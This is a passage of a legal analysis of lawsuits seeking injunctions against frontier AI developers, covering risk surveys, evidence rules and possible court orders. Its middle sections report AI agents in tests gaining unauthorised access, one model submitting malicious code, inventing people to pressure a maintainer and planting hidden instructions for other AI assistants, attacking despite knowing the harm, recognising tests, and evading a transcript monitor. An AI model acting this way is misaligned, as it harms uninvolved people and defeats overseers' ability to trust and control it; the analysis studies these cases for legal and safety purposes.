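Weaver and Kysar call this pattern "nihilism", a term they take from the legal scholar Linda Ross Meyer. Judges treat a catastrophe as too big for law and leave the losses with the victims. Weaver and Kysar trace the pattern to a 1985 decision about the New York blackout of 1977, in which a 77-year-old man fell on the unlit stairs of his apartment building. Earlier litigation had established the electricity company's negligence, but the state's highest court still rejected his claim, partly because it feared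 "crushing exposure to liability" if everyone in his position could sue.

Weaver and Kysar's criticism is fair for *Comer*, but less so for *American Electric Power*, since a judge has good reason to defer when Congress has given an expert agency the power to act. In the carp case, decided two months later, Judge Wood found no comparable statute. Congress had paid for barriers and studies but had set no standards for keeping the fish out, so the nuisance claim could proceed, although the court denied the injunction. Weaver and Kysar also concede that the climate plaintiffs might well have lost on the merits. They want judges to hear such claims and give reasons, even when they rule against the plaintiffs.

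These cases are an imperfect guide to improbable disasters, because the sea was already rising at Kivalina and the hurricane had already struck Mississippi. The judges were reluctant to act because of the size of the problem and the number of people who had contributed to it. A plaintiff suing over frontier AI would face the same reluctance and would also have to show that the catastrophe could happen. It may therefore be a mistake to begin by arguing that AI could cause human extinction. A plaintiff who asked for a limited order, such as a short pause for tests, would give the judge less reason to leave the matter to Congress.

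The Dutch court that used Hand's factors did reach the merits. In *Urgenda* (2015), an environmental foundation and 886 individuals sued the government over its climate policy. The judges considered the chance of dangerous climate change, the damage it would do and the burden of preventing it. They described the damage without putting a price on it and found that the cost of prevention was not a serious obstacle. They ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, relying on human rights law.

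The government had argued that the country produced only 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions, so the order would achieve almost nothing. The judges answered that every emission, however small, adds to the danger. The formula supports their answer, because a small Δp multiplied by an enormous H can still exceed a modest C. But this reasoning applies less well to AI, because if one company does not build a model, a competitor may soon build it.

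## What a court would need to be shown, and what it could order, in a frontier AI case

A judge willing to weigh a small chance of disaster against the disaster's size would still need evidence of how large the chance is. By late 2026 experts had estimated the risk of catastrophe in surveys and interviews, and testers had recorded AI agents attacking real people's computers. Little data supports the estimates, although they concern harms that might justify a drastic order. The attacks are well documented but did little damage.

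### Surveys and forecasts

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. People who attend such events are not a representative sample, but a survey of researchers can also be skewed, though less so, if worried researchers are more likely to reply.

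*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is more useful to a plaintiff because it sets a time limit and separates the risks. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. They answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. On average, they put the chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks if companies and governments took no new precautions, and at 12 per cent for both with "pragmatic" precautions.

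A lawyer could easily misuse these figures. The experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The risks overlap, so the 24 percentages cannot be added together. The 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong. A judge would need an estimate of how much precautions by the defendants would reduce the risk, since an order would bind only them. The fall of nine or ten percentage points assumes that companies and governments generally take precautions.

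Some current and former researchers at the companies have put the chance of extinction much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, which is about 1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

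Irving's figure is of little use in court because it has no time frame, so it can't show that the harm is imminent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about such estimates generally. Williams's figure would pass a "more likely than not" test if a judge believed it. It might also help Florida, whose evidence rules let a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's work. But Williams was describing the whole industry, and a judge would want to know how he arrived at 70 per cent.

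*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, with nine-tenths of their answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas the human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The models' closer agreement proves little because they learned from much of the same text, probably including the human surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

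### Whether a judge would admit the estimates

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors and whether the field accepts it. Florida has adopted nearly the same rule. Illinois courts mainly consider whether the field accepts the method, and California courts exclude speculative expert testimony under *Sargon*.

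One person's estimate of the chance of extinction does badly under any of these rules, because nobody can test it before the event and its error rate is unknown. The other side's lawyer would quote Saeri and colleagues' own statement that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists further weaknesses of expert surveys: the wording of a question can change the answers, the people who respond may be unrepresentative, and respondents may fix on the first number they see.

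A plaintiff could still use the surveys to show that many informed people take the danger seriously. That would help to meet a requirement of credible evidence or, if a statute allowed it, to support the kind of "reasonable medical concern" that persuaded the judges in *Reserve Mining*. It would not establish a numerical probability of harm. Judges usually decide on injunctions without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude doubtful evidence and can give it little weight instead. They are even more lenient about evidence at the preliminary stage.

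The better approach is to break the prediction into parts. One expert could testify about how often agents leave their test environments, a second about which systems they can break into, and a third about what would happen if a hospital or waterworks lost those systems. Other experts could check much of that testimony. A judge could then see where evidence is lacking, which a single figure of 10 or 70 per cent would not show.

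Finding those experts may be hard. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many specialists outside the AI companies used to work for them, and may still own shares in them or have friends there. Independent testers need the companies' permission to examine their models, so the testers have reason not to offend them. A judge could avoid some of these problems by appointing a neutral expert, as in *Reserve Mining*.

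### What developers' own reports prove

Developers publish a "system card" with most new models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. They can be frank about the risks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

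That admission makes it hard for the company to call such misuse unforeseeable. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "it will probably happen". The same document also shows that the company is taking precautions, which would have impressed the judge in the Louisville gunpowder case.

Incident reports are stronger evidence because they describe what models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A later account by Anthropic covers four, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside firm. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

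A developer can also offer test results in its defence. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for signs that they would sabotage research and confirmed none. That result helps a developer accused of building treacherous models, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would attack strangers to finish its task.

### The UK test of July 2026

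The fullest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In a July 2026 hacking exercise, AISI had AI agents try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

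In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other programmers' AI assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute added that in several cases the attempts failed only narrowly, and that alert people stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

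Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the true rate were 20 per cent a run, the chance of at least one more such episode in ten runs would be 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), enough to meet the "highly probable" standard. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but these were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

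The rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The institute says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The test is therefore much stronger support for an order about how people test these models than for an order against using them.

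In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the notes the model used to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, although with all 16 pieces it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

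Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would do real harm. A judge should therefore give little weight to a developer's evidence that its model answers ethical questions well. The seventh model, the newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. Anthropic could present that as proof that it is solving the problem, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the improvement came partly from the model recognising that it was being tested. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

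### Harm from training, internal use and public release

Imminent harm is hardest to prove when a plaintiff seeks to stop a company from training a model. A model in training usually endangers nobody outside the company unless it can reach the internet or somebody steals its weights. The plaintiff therefore has to predict what the company will do with the finished model, and the company can say that it will decide later. The plaintiff's best reply is that nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and that the company's staff will start using it at once.

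The danger looks most immediate during internal use. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the open-source project happened in tests, not in ordinary use by customers. UK AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents working in an "internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public models. Ramakrishnan observes that negligence would cover a model that escapes during internal use, but product liability would not. Like negligence, public nuisance does not depend on a sale.

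A public release has a definite date, which helps a plaintiff show that the danger is near. The date matters less if customers will use the model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it and a judge might reasonably wait for signs of trouble. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the English reading of "imminent" in *Hooper* would let a judge intervene before publication.

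### Misuse by third parties

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that modern American courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have spent years warning about misuse, so they would struggle to say they had not foreseen it. But courts have sometimes protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable crimes, because judges thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Different states may well treat AI developers differently.

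A developer whose own agent escapes has no criminal to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm gets out of the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable for carelessness under existing law.

The plaintiff must still show that the agent's conduct is a legal wrong. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, but causes the owner to spend money investigating. He says tort law offers no remedy for that, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they had not harmed Intel's computers. He suggests that judges could borrow from computer crime statutes to create a new duty of care. Until they do, a plaintiff may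 be better off relying on those statutes through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Other developers who would continue

An order against one company does not bind its rivals, as the judge in Hunt's case pointed out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that ending the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. No court can provide that coordination, but how much this weakens a lawsuit depends on the harm.

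Suppose five companies run equally careless tests, and each is equally likely to let an agent escape and attack a hospital. Stopping one of them removes a fifth of the risk. Now suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and any of the five companies' models would do. Stopping one company removes almost none of the risk, because the terrorist will use another model.

This arithmetic is harder to apply to extinction through loss of control. If the danger comes from whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system, stopping the leader may only delay the disaster or let a less careful company get there first. The delay might also give everyone time to make the technology safer. A plaintiff would need evidence of how rivals, including those in other countries, would respond to an injunction.

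### The harm that fits the standards best

A plaintiff has the best chance of winning an injunction against the threat of a cyberattack by an escaped agent. Such attacks have already happened, they can begin during testing, the developer's own system carries them out, and stopping one careless developer does some good even if the others continue. But the plaintiff would still lack proof, as Florida does in its motion, that an attack will kill people or disable something essential.

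Help with a biological weapon comes second. Everyone accepts that pathogens can kill, as everyone at Wilsonville accepted that cyanide could. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that frontier AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. But a criminal still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and use it, and may be able to get the same help from another model. The plaintiff would need to show what the defendant's model adds to the help available without it.

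Human extinction is the harm least suited to an injunction claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors. A plaintiff who takes on that burden gains very little, because a threat to a single city would already be serious enough for an injunction. The four nonprofits may have recognized this, since the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

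| Threatened harm | Evidence of probability | Imminence | Causation | Effect of stopping one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an escaped agent | Strong for another break-in, weak for deaths | Can happen in any test | The developer's own system attacks | Removes that company's share of the risk |
| Help with a biological weapon | Expert opinion and tests of capability | Begins with release or theft of the model | A criminal must act too | Small if rivals' models are as useful |
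| Human extinction | Surveys and personal estimates | Disputed, often with no date | A long chain of events | Unknown, and possibly harmful |

### Concord v. Anthropic and the wording of an order

A plaintiff who proved the danger would still have to draft an order that the company could understand and obey. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic of copying song lyrics to train its model Claude. They asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the company from using their lyrics in future training. Eumi Lee, a federal judge in California, refused on 25 March 2025.

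One reason was the scope of the request. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, a law firm analysis, quotes her description of the list of works as "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding". The publishers had not said how many songs the order would cover, or given Anthropic a definite way to check whether it was complying. They had tried to narrow the request by promising not to demand that Anthropic retrain existing models or take them off the market, but it remained vague.

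Songs can at least be listed one by one. "More capable than the current best model" and "adequate safeguards" are much vaguer, and a company that guesses wrong about what they mean risks penalties for contempt. The nonprofits' proposed ceiling would have to name the tests that measure capability and the scores that count as too high. Florida's proposed order would have to specify what the guardrails must achieve and who approves them.

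Judge Lee also found no irreparable harm. The publishers said that Anthropic had damaged their reputation, but that damage seemed to come mostly from Claude's output, and the two sides had already settled that part of the motion. The publishers had not shown that training by itself had reduced their licence fees, or that money could not make up the loss. A plaintiff who fears mass deaths will easily show that money is inadequate, but must also show that the harm would come from the conduct that the order would stop. Florida's evidence about ChatGPT's users is weak on the same point.

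### A ban on training, a ban on release, outside testing and containment

A ban on training would prevent the widest range of harms, but it is the hardest order to justify. A court could define the ban most clearly by the amount of computing used. California's 2025 frontier AI statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which a company can count. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with less of it. A ban on new training would also leave existing models unrestricted, as Florida's proposal would.

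A ban on release is easier to write and enforce. The judge can forbid the company from offering a named model to customers or publishing its weights, and any breach would soon be obvious. The ban would reduce the risk of misuse, but the company's staff could still run the model, so it suits the biological threat better than the threat of an escaped agent. An order that barred only publishing the weights would burden the company much less and would still prevent the one step that nobody can reverse.

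The judge could instead allow release only after outside testing. The order would have to specify the testers, the tests and the results that count as a pass. The tests can be dangerous, since Anthropic's four incidents and the British one all happened in outside evaluations. They may also make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised simulations so often that they could not trust the results. Outside testing would still give the judge more information than the developer's unsupported word, and a neutral tester could report directly to the judge.

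Containment duties fit the evidence best. The lessons that UK AISI drew from its own incident would make a reasonable first draft:

- give an agent internet access only when the testers can justify it;
- limit which addresses it can reach;
- watch the test as it runs, with the power to block an action;
- check beforehand that the agent can complete the task by the intended route.

An inspector could check each of these. The judge could also require the defendant to report an escape within a fixed time, which would help outsiders seek a stronger order if containment failed.

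Monitoring alone would not be enough. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the automated monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model had reasoned that the attack was acceptable. The order should therefore require barriers that do not depend on the model's reasoning, such as a physically separate network. Containment would do little to stop a criminal from using a model after its release. A judge worried about both dangers could order containment now and set a condition on later release, following the graduated order in *Reserve Mining*.

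### Hardship, supervision and reach beyond one state

The balance of hardships favours the narrower orders. Careful testing takes engineers' time and causes some delay, but a developer that says it already tests carefully could hardly argue that an order to do so would ruin it. A ban on training could idle billions of dollars' worth of chips and deprive the public of the next model's benefits. It could also increase risk. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing bankruptcy from damages may gamble on even riskier work to save itself. An expensive injunction could have the same effect if it left the company free to take risks elsewhere.

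Judges have supervised technical orders before. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code, and the court kept parts of the judgment in force until 2011. A similar committee could inspect an AI developer's test environments. It would have to work faster than the Microsoft committee did, because a developer may replace its best model within months. The judge would also have to find members with no ties to the industry.

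An injunction binds people and companies, so it can cover conduct outside the court's territory. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could order an American to stop selling counterfeit watches in Mexico. A California court could likewise order a company based in San Francisco not to move forbidden work to a subsidiary abroad, but it could not bind an independent developer in another country.

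A state court would face constitutional objections if it tried to set rules for the whole nation. Those objections have been weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, nearly all of them raised in other states. But that law governed sales in California, whereas an order from a Florida judge about what engineers in California may train would interfere more directly with another state's affairs. State courts could also issue conflicting orders, with one allowing a model after testing and another forbidding it.

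### Whether judges should make these orders

The optimistic argument for such suits starts from familiar law. It is already unlawful to endanger people's lives recklessly or to build a bridge with bad materials, so stopping a company from building a dangerous system it does not know how to control should not require a special statute. But courts are most comfortable forbidding conduct that closely resembles something that has already hurt people, and the parties would dispute whether the next frontier model resembles the last one closely enough.

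The law on abnormally dangerous activities offers some support. Under it, people who store explosives in a town must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably be classed as abnormally dangerous if, for example, models became able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves, as some since have. They add that courts are reluctant to extend the category. If courts did extend it to frontier AI, the developer would have to pay after an accident, but a plaintiff who wanted an injunction would still have to prove the threat.

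Law360's headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests that many lawyers doubt these suits can succeed. One objection is that the orders would amount to legislation. *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the suit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI over his suicide at 16, says that the injunction they want "amounts to public policy". They asked for age checks, parental controls, automatic refusals and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The same objection would apply more strongly to a nationwide ceiling on AI capabilities.

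The injunctions against Kirk's powder magazine and the nitroglycerin in Indiana show that tort law can address harms before they happen, contrary to the same commentary's claim that it deals entirely with past harms. The commentary's better argument is that experts are bad at predicting which harms will come. It says legislators and researchers worried for years about AI and elections, while almost nobody prepared for a chatbot that flattered a suicidal teenager. They would have learned more by waiting for real cases. That is a good reason to wait for harms on that scale, but not for harms where the first case could kill a million people.

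The same weakness in the tort system leads Ramakrishnan to a different conclusion. He wants legislatures to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, and to empower independent experts or officials to check their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

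Two of his objections to damages apply differently to injunctions. He says that the threat of damages cannot deter a harm so large that it would bankrupt the company. An injunction avoids that problem because a court can issue it before the harm occurs. He also says that the fear of being sued discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. Injunctions could make this worse, though a judge could counter it by ordering testing and disclosure. That order would bind only the companies that had been sued, whereas a statute could require the same of every developer in the country.
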